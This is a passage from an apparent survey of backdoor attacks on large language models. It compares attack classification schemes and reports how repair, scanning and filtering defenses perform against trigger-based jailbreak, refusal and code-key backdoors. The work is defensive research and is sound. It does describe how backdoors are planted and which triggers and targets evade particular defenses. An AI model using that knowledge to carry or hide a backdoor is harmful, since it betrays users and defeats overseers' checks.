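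More dimensions also give the people applying a classification more chances to disagree. Fendley and colleagues discuss the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* alongside attacks that have no explicit trigger, because the backdoor responds to a date. Someone else could reasonably record the year in the prompt as a fixed string, which would make the trigger concrete. Even a formal definition may not help, since Fendley and colleagues define a score for "human label disagreement" that adds one whenever a person agrees with the label, so a higher score means more agreement.

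Neither Fendley and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report how often two people independently gave an attack the same label, and Hong and colleagues don't report this in their account of the coding. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to first group the papers by study type, modality and attacker access, then reviewed them by hand and revised the labels several times. Repeated revision can make labels more consistent, but it doesn't show whether another team would choose the same ones.

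The closest thing to an agreement figure comes from an error described in the previous section. Zhou and colleagues put four of 31 attacks in one phase in their text and another in their table, so their two codings matched for 87% of attacks on a single axis. If every column matched at that rate and errors were independent, two codings would match completely on four columns about 58% of the time, and on ten columns about 25% of the time. This is only an illustration, since errors often occur together and some columns are easier to code than others. A mismatch also does less harm in a profile than in a single label, because the profile's other columns may still be right.

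A survey that did measure agreement would have to allow for chance, especially in columns where nearly every attack has the same entry. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder marks 95% of attacks as "insertion or replacement" and 5% as "deletion", and they agree on 95% of attacks. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.47. Despite their high overall agreement, the coders disagree on two-thirds of the attacks that at least one of them marks as deletion.

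## Which axis best predicts the defenses that apply and work?

Recording more properties of an attack helps a defender only if some of them predict which defenses to use. One way to compare classifications is to count how often a defender who knows only an attack's class can correctly predict which defenses apply and work. Applicability comes first, because a defense can't work if nobody can run it.

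### Does model repair have anything to repair?

The ten attacks that the surveys placed in different classes can be sorted by whether the attacker left altered weights for a repair method to act on. On a first pass, the answer is yes for VPI, *Instructions as Backdoors*, the malicious adapters, BadEdit, TA2 and the in-context attack by Kandpal and colleagues, and no for TrojLLM, ICLAttack, BadChain and PoisonedRAG.

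Suppose the defender always gives the more common answer within an attack's class $c$. The number of correct answers is then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c} \max\big(n_c^{\text{yes}},\; n_c^{\text{no}}\big)$$

where $n_c^{\text{yes}}$ and $n_c^{\text{no}}$ count the attacks in the class with each answer.

| Survey | Class | Yes | No | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PEFT | 3 | 1 | 3 |
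| | Full-parameter | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | No fine-tuning | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pre-training | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| | Inference | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Predictions based on the fine-tuning classes are correct for seven attacks, and those based on the pipeline stages are correct for nine. Always answering yes would be correct for six, so stage seems to be clearly the better predictor.

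The lead depends on a doubtful answer about TA2, which adds steering vectors to the model's activations. Li and colleagues' benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*, ticks "weights" for this kind of attack in a summary table, but its appendix describes vectors that act while the model runs. The tick probably means that the attacker needs access to the weights, not that the attacker changes them. If the answer for TA2 becomes no, the fine-tuning classes score 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and the stages also score 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, because the pre-training class then has one yes and one no. Always giving the same answer scores 5.

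TrojLLM is also an arguable case. Zhou and colleagues list fine-pruning and distillation among its known defenses, and both change the model. The attacker left the weights alone, so there is no damage to repair, but changing the model might still disrupt a prompt that the attacker tuned to the original model. The table shows the scores for every combination of answers.

| Altered weights in TA2? | Altered weights in TrojLLM? | Always the same answer | Fine-tuning method | Pipeline stage |
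|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| No | No | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Either axis can score higher, depending on the answers to two debatable questions. No survey supplies these yes-or-no answers, and ten attacks is a very small sample, so the exercise is only an illustration. The scoring rule also favors small classes, so a survey that gave every attack its own class would score ten out of ten.

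The placements are debatable too. If both doubtful answers are set to no, the fine-tuning classes give wrong predictions only for PoisonedRAG and TrojLLM. Neither attack trains any parameters, so both arguably belong under "no fine-tuning", and moving them there raises the score to 10. Zhou and colleagues describe inference as the phase when nobody can modify the model or its training data. By that description, the attack by Kandpal and colleagues belongs under fine-tuning and TA2 belongs under inference, and moving those two also gives a score of 10.

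Both axes separate attacks that change the weights from attacks that don't when they are used consistently, and the surveys' errors matter more than their choice of axis. But consistent use wouldn't help with every scheme. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, the class for attacks on large language models holds four attacks that change the weights and four that don't. Using the survey's classes to predict whether an attack changes the weights gives the right answer for five of nine attacks, no better than assuming that every attack does.

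### Is there poisoned training data to screen?

Training-data screening is an option only if the attacker trained the model on a poisoned dataset and the defender holds that dataset at some point.

The answer to the first question is yes for VPI, *Instructions as Backdoors*, the malicious adapters and the attack by Kandpal and colleagues. It is no for BadEdit, because the attacker needs only a few samples to guide the edit. Li and colleagues used between 13 and 23, and the victim never trains on them.

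The answer to the second question is yes only for VPI and *Instructions as Backdoors*, in which the victim does the training. In the other two attacks, the attacker trains in private and publishes only the result.

The next table compares the two surveys' classifications with a simpler one, based on whether the backdoor is in the weights or somewhere else. In the table, TA2 and TrojLLM count as attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

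| Question | Always the same answer | Fine-tuning method | Pipeline stage | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there altered weights to repair? | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Is there a poisoned training set? | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Does the defender hold that training set? | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

### Location and access

Location perfectly predicts which defenses apply, but this is true by definition, so researchers learn nothing from it about how backdoors work. For example, if the backdoor is in the weights, there are altered weights to repair.

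The location axis is still useful because a defender can often establish the location, for example by comparing file hashes, without knowing the trigger, the target behavior or the attack's name.

The backdoor's location predicts the answer to the last question no better than always answering no. VPI and a malicious adapter both put the backdoor in the weights, but the defender handles the poisoned data only with VPI. Access also limits repair, since the customer of a closed model can't change its weights. A defender therefore needs to know both where the backdoor is and which materials they can access.

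Those materials include more than the model. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what 15 repair methods require. Ten need clean data from the task the model performs, and two others, SANDE and BEEAR, need some knowledge of the target output. A defender could not have determined from any of the surveys' attack classes whether they had that data or knowledge.

### The attacks in BackdoorLLM

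Whether a defense works is harder to predict than whether it applies, and requires experiments. *BackdoorLLM* (Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports more than 200 experiments covering eight attacks, seven kinds of target behavior, six model architectures and seven defenses. It sorts the attacks into four classes by what the attacker manipulates.

| Class | Attacks | Where the backdoor is |
|---|---|---|
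| Data poisoning | BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA | Weights |
| Weight poisoning | BadEdit | Weights |
| Hidden-state attack | TA2 | Activations |
| Chain-of-thought attack | BadChain | Prompt |

The models were GPT-2, three sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with a few others in some tests. The classes partly predict which models are at risk. BadEdit became weaker on newer and larger models. On film reviews without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 gave the target label for 99.5% of triggered inputs and Llama-3-8B for 60.7%. The trigger had only a small effect on Llama-3-8B, which gave that label 48.1% of the time without it.

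BadChain, by contrast, worked more often on the more capable model. On grade-school mathematics, its false reasoning step led to the attacker's exact answer in 8.6% of cases with Llama-2-7B and 84.4% with Llama-3-70B. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason well to follow a false step to its conclusion.

TA2 had an erratic effect on Llama-2-13B. When the model wrote freely, the attack slightly lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered, from 28.3% to 25.4%. When the model only had to choose between two prepared answers, the attack raised the share of harmful choices from 25.2% to 98.5%.

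### The defenses in BackdoorLLM

Li and colleagues tested the defenses only against data poisoning, because they found no public defenses for the other classes. They planted all five backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat by training a LoRA adapter on poisoned instructions. Only the trigger and the target behavior varied between tests. The fine-tuning method, the pipeline stage and the location stayed the same, so the results can't show whether any of those three axes predicts how well a defense works.

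BadNets used a made-up word, placed at random in the instruction. VPI used a fixed phrase about OpenAI at the start, whereas the original VPI attack responds to a topic in any wording. Sleeper used a phrase giving the year. MTBA used any one of these three triggers, and CTBA used all three at once. All five insert text, so the benchmark doesn't test defenses against triggers based on syntax or style.

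There were two target behaviors. In the refusal attacks, the model turns down a harmless request with a stock apology. In the jailbreak attacks, it answers a harmful request. The defenses were:

- fine-tuning on 100 clean examples
- quantization, which stores each weight in only 4 bits
- pruning, which sets half the weights to zero
- a search for the best temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is
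- CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words using a reference model
- CROW, which trains the model to keep its internal state consistent between layers
- asking GPT-4 to judge whether an input contains a trigger.

GPT-4 struggled to recognize triggered inputs in the refusal task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for the other six.

| Attack | None | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Pruning | Temperature | CleanGen | CROW |
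|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | | | | | | | |
| BadNets | 94.5 | 70.1 | 97.9 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
| VPI | 99.0 | 11.2 | 95.4 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Sleeper | 54.9 | 8.5 | 43.2 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MTBA | 89.9 | 62.5 | 93.2 | 32.5 | 18.3 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| CTBA | 82.2 | 37.7 | 77.8 | 48.5 | 19.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 38.0 | 81.5 | 27.2 | 18.1 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
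| **Jailbreak** | | | | | | | |
| BadNets | 87.9 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 44.4 | 81.8 |
| VPI | 81.8 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 35.4 | 83.6 |
| Sleeper | 82.8 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 83.7 | 38.4 | 89.1 |
| MTBA | 83.8 | 83.7 | 79.8 | 85.9 | 80.8 | 39.4 | 85.1 |
| CTBA | 84.9 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 53.5 | 88.4 |
| Average | 84.2 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 83.6 | 42.2 | 85.6 |

The "None" figures for jailbreaks come from the benchmark's main attack results. The paper's defense table lists different figures, averaging 96.1%, which are identical to its results for misclassified film reviews and look like a copying error. Li and colleagues report that some defenses raised the jailbreak success rate, which is true with the figures above but not with those in the defense table.

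The results follow the target behavior closely. For every defense except quantization, the worst result on refusals was better than the best result on jailbreaks. CROW, for example, left at most 11.7% of refusal attacks working and at least 81.8% of jailbreaks. Changing the trigger never changed CROW's results by that much.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. A stock apology gives the model one fixed output to link with the trigger, and a defense can overwrite that link, whereas answers to harmful requests vary. Fine-tuning may also weaken the model's safety training, which helps a jailbreak succeed.

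An untampered Llama-2-7B-Chat already answered 26.3% of the harmful requests that contained a trigger, so a repair could not be expected to bring jailbreaks near zero. Measured from that level, CleanGen undid nearly three-quarters of the backdoor's effect by lowering the average jailbreak rate to 42.2%. The temperature that reduced refusals the most was 3.0, at which a model's word choice becomes very random. The benchmark detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", so part of that reduction may come from answers that made little sense.

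The trigger did affect how well ordinary fine-tuning worked. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of VPI's refusal attack from 99.0% to 11.2% but left BadNets at 70.1%. The difference could be because VPI's trigger was a phrase or because it always came first, and the tests can't separate the two explanations.

### When refusals are the hard case

Fixed wording does not reliably make a backdoor easy to remove. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that most of the repair methods it compared left a refusal backdoor working close to 100% of the time, even though the backdoor's target was again one fixed sentence.

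They used newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters each. They also changed the benchmark's training data, because models trained on the original often gave the backdoor's refusal to harmful requests even when the trigger was absent. The new data taught the models to keep the backdoor's refusal separate from their ordinary ones, which may have made the backdoor harder to remove. The label "refusal" is therefore too broad to predict how well a repair will work.

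The same experiments still show that target behavior has a large effect. Kim and colleagues tested an insult, a refusal, and the insertion of a secret key into code, each with a word trigger and a year trigger. Both repair methods, OSFT and the paper's own NEEDLE, require the defender to know the trigger. OSFT inserts the trigger into 100 ordinary instructions and trains the model to answer them normally. The table shows the range of ASR that remained after repair across both triggers and both models.

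| Target behavior | After OSFT | After NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0% to 1% | 0.5% to 3% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 0% to 15.5% |
| Secret key in code | 84% to 91.5% | 0% |

OSFT was given the full trigger in every case but still failed against the code backdoor, probably because that backdoor required both the trigger and a request for code. OSFT's examples were general instructions, which the model would mostly have answered normally even with the trigger, so training on them taught it little. A defender who knew the trigger but not the target behavior could easily make the same mistake of choosing examples that don't activate the backdoor.

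NEEDLE edits the weights directly. The defender compares the model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction $b$ that represents the backdoor. They also find a small set of directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Let $u$ be the part of $b$ that is perpendicular to all the refusal directions. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's internal state, the basic edit is

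$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, multiplying by $b^{\top}$ gives $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so the matrix's output no longer has any component along the backdoor direction. Because $u$ is perpendicular to the refusal directions, the edit doesn't change the output along them.

This protection was necessary because, in one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction alone increased harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the full method. The protection also explains why refusal backdoors were NEEDLE's weak point, because the behavior the defender wants to remove overlaps with the behavior the method is designed to keep.

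No attack axis explains why CROW's results varied so much between models. Against the same six attacks, it left an average ASR of 5.0% on Gemma and 63.3% on Qwen. It also lowered Gemma's performance on standard tests by 14.8%. A defender who relied on figures published for a different model could be badly misled, even if they had classified the attack correctly.

### Changing the trigger while keeping the behavior

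A fairer comparison of trigger form and target behavior would change one and hold the other fixed. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing so. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

They first checked whether different backdoors, all of them jailbreaks, change a model in similar ways. For each trigger, they averaged the difference it made to the model's activations, then compared these averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same form and 0.6 to 0.8 between a word trigger and a style or syntax trigger.

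The defense transferred well between trigger forms. With a made-up word as the dummy trigger, it worked on all three unknown triggers in Llama-3.1-8B. The table also shows results for three older methods on the same backdoors.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
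| Question syntax | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The defense did not transfer between behaviors. When the dummy backdoor produced an insult and the unknown one was a jailbreak, removing the dummy barely reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate, even though both had word triggers. For this defense, the target behavior matters far more than the form of the trigger.

The cross-behavior test used only one pair of behaviors, in one direction, and Iwahana and colleagues report single runs. The defender also has to know the target behavior in advance. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors to cover different possible behaviors, but they haven't tested this.

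Trigger form still affected how well the older methods worked, but the triggers ranked differently than they do for filters. Clean fine-tuning worked better against a syntax trigger than against a random string, whereas ONION detects odd strings and misses syntax. BEEAR did well against the random string but cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. A defender can't use a ranking of triggers from research on query filters to choose a repair.

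The attacker's fine-tuning method made little difference. Iwahana and colleagues repeated the test with full-parameter tuning on a smaller Qwen model, and the dummy method cut the attack success rate from 82–95% to 2–6%. The defender's tuning method can matter more. Luong and Chen found that LoRA failed to overwrite backdoors that full tuning weakened.

### A repair that transfers between behaviors

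*Plato's Form*, released in February 2026, complicates the case for target behavior. Its method, ProtoPurify, looks for features that backdoors share in the weights:

1. The defender trains pairs of models from the same base model, one on clean data and one with a known backdoor, and subtracts one set of weights from the other.
2. Averaging these differences over several attacks gives a prototype of what a backdoor does to the weights. The defender makes one prototype for each training dataset and picks the one most similar to the suspect model's own update.
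3. In the layers where the similarity is high, the defender splits the update into singular components and shrinks those that align with the prototype.

Chen and colleagues built prototypes from classification tasks, in which the target is a wrong label, and used them to defend models that write free text. Across three attacks on each of two models, the attack success rate fell from 59.5–100% to 6–9%. The defender did not need to know the exact target behavior, perhaps because the prototype averages over several attacks while a dummy backdoor copies only one.

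They also compared attacks that change the weights in different ways. BadNet trains the model on poisoned data, while BadEdit edits the weights directly. Both use a simple text trigger. The composite backdoor attack (CBA) needs several triggers at once, and VPI uses a topic as its trigger. The table gives the remaining ASR, averaged from their results on five classification datasets.

| Attack | CROW, Llama 3 | CROW, Mistral | ProtoPurify, Llama 3 | ProtoPurify, Mistral |
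|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 40.0% | 27.4% | 8.4% | 12.0% |
| BadEdit | 62.8% | 59.6% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| CBA | 23.6% | 59.9% | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| VPI | 15.6% | 33.0% | 13.0% | 21.8% |

ProtoPurify worked about equally well whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the model directly. It was least effective against the topic trigger, and in one test 33.1% of VPI attacks still worked, well above the under 10% reported in the paper's abstract. CROW was much less effective against BadEdit than against BadNet on both models, so the injection method did matter for that defense. The hardest attack to defend against also differed between the two defenses.

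ProtoPurify worked better when the defender knew more about the attack. When the defender built prototypes from attacks with the suspected type of trigger, ASR was consistently lower than with randomly chosen attacks. Prototypes that included the suspected task lowered ASR by 8.0 points on one dataset and 3.4 on another.

The method needs the original base model and a set of simulated attacks for each architecture. All the backdoors tested were in the weights, so the results don't show whether the method works on backdoors in prompts or document stores.

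### Scanning a model

Diagnosis depends on different properties from repair, and the one to know is how the backdoor was injected. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly a model's weight update aligned with their backdoor prototype. Clean models averaged 0.49, and models edited by BadEdit averaged 2.11. Models with CBA, which uses poisoned data, averaged 0.54, well within the normal variation among clean models. A defender who scanned weights this way would catch the edited models but could easily miss the CBA models.

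Other scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews one from Microsoft that extracts memorized training examples and looks for strings that recur in them. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors whose target was a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the target was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. According to the review, it may also miss triggers that depend on context.

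*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, tested a simple search that ranks candidate strings by how often each produces the bad behavior. The search recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three more sophisticated methods, which used gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered it and instead found strings that would jailbreak the model even without the backdoor. The simple search can succeed only if the trigger is among the candidate strings and the defender can recognize the bad behavior, so both trigger form and target behavior matter.

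Other researchers describe the same two limits. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers are still hard to detect when they vary or consist of a general feature of the text. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that many detectors rely on the trigger being narrow and explicit, and don't generalize to backdoors that spread misinformation.

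### What to know before choosing a defense

Trigger form matters most for query filters, which have to find the trigger in the text. Target behavior matters most for output checks such as ConfGuard and for repairs that train against a particular behavior, such as OSFT and the dummy backdoor. Neither matters most for every kind of repair. The table lists what a defender would need to know for each family of defense. It splits model diagnosis into two kinds because they depend on different properties.

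| Defense | To know whether it applies | To judge whether it is likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data screening | Whether the attacker poisoned data that the defender holds | Trigger form, whether the poisoned labels look wrong, and the number and share of poisoned samples |
| Weight scanning | Whether the backdoor is in weights the defender can read, and whether there is a trusted base model or a set of known examples | How the attacker changed the weights, and whether the scanner suits the model |
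| Trigger reconstruction | Whether the defender can run the model and, for some methods, read its internals | Whether the trigger is a fixed string, and whether the target behavior is fixed or easy to recognize |
| Model repair | Whether the backdoor is in weights the defender can change, and whether they have the clean data, base model or trigger the method needs | Target behavior for methods that train against it, then trigger form, injection method and the particular model |
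| Query filtering | Whether the trigger arrives in text the defender can check | Trigger form, and the length of the text |
| Inspection of prompts and retrieved text | Whether the backdoor is in text the defender can read | Whether the planted text looks different from ordinary instructions, examples or documents |
| Output checks | Whether the defender can see the answers and, for some methods, word probabilities or a clean reference model | Target behavior, especially whether its wording is fixed |
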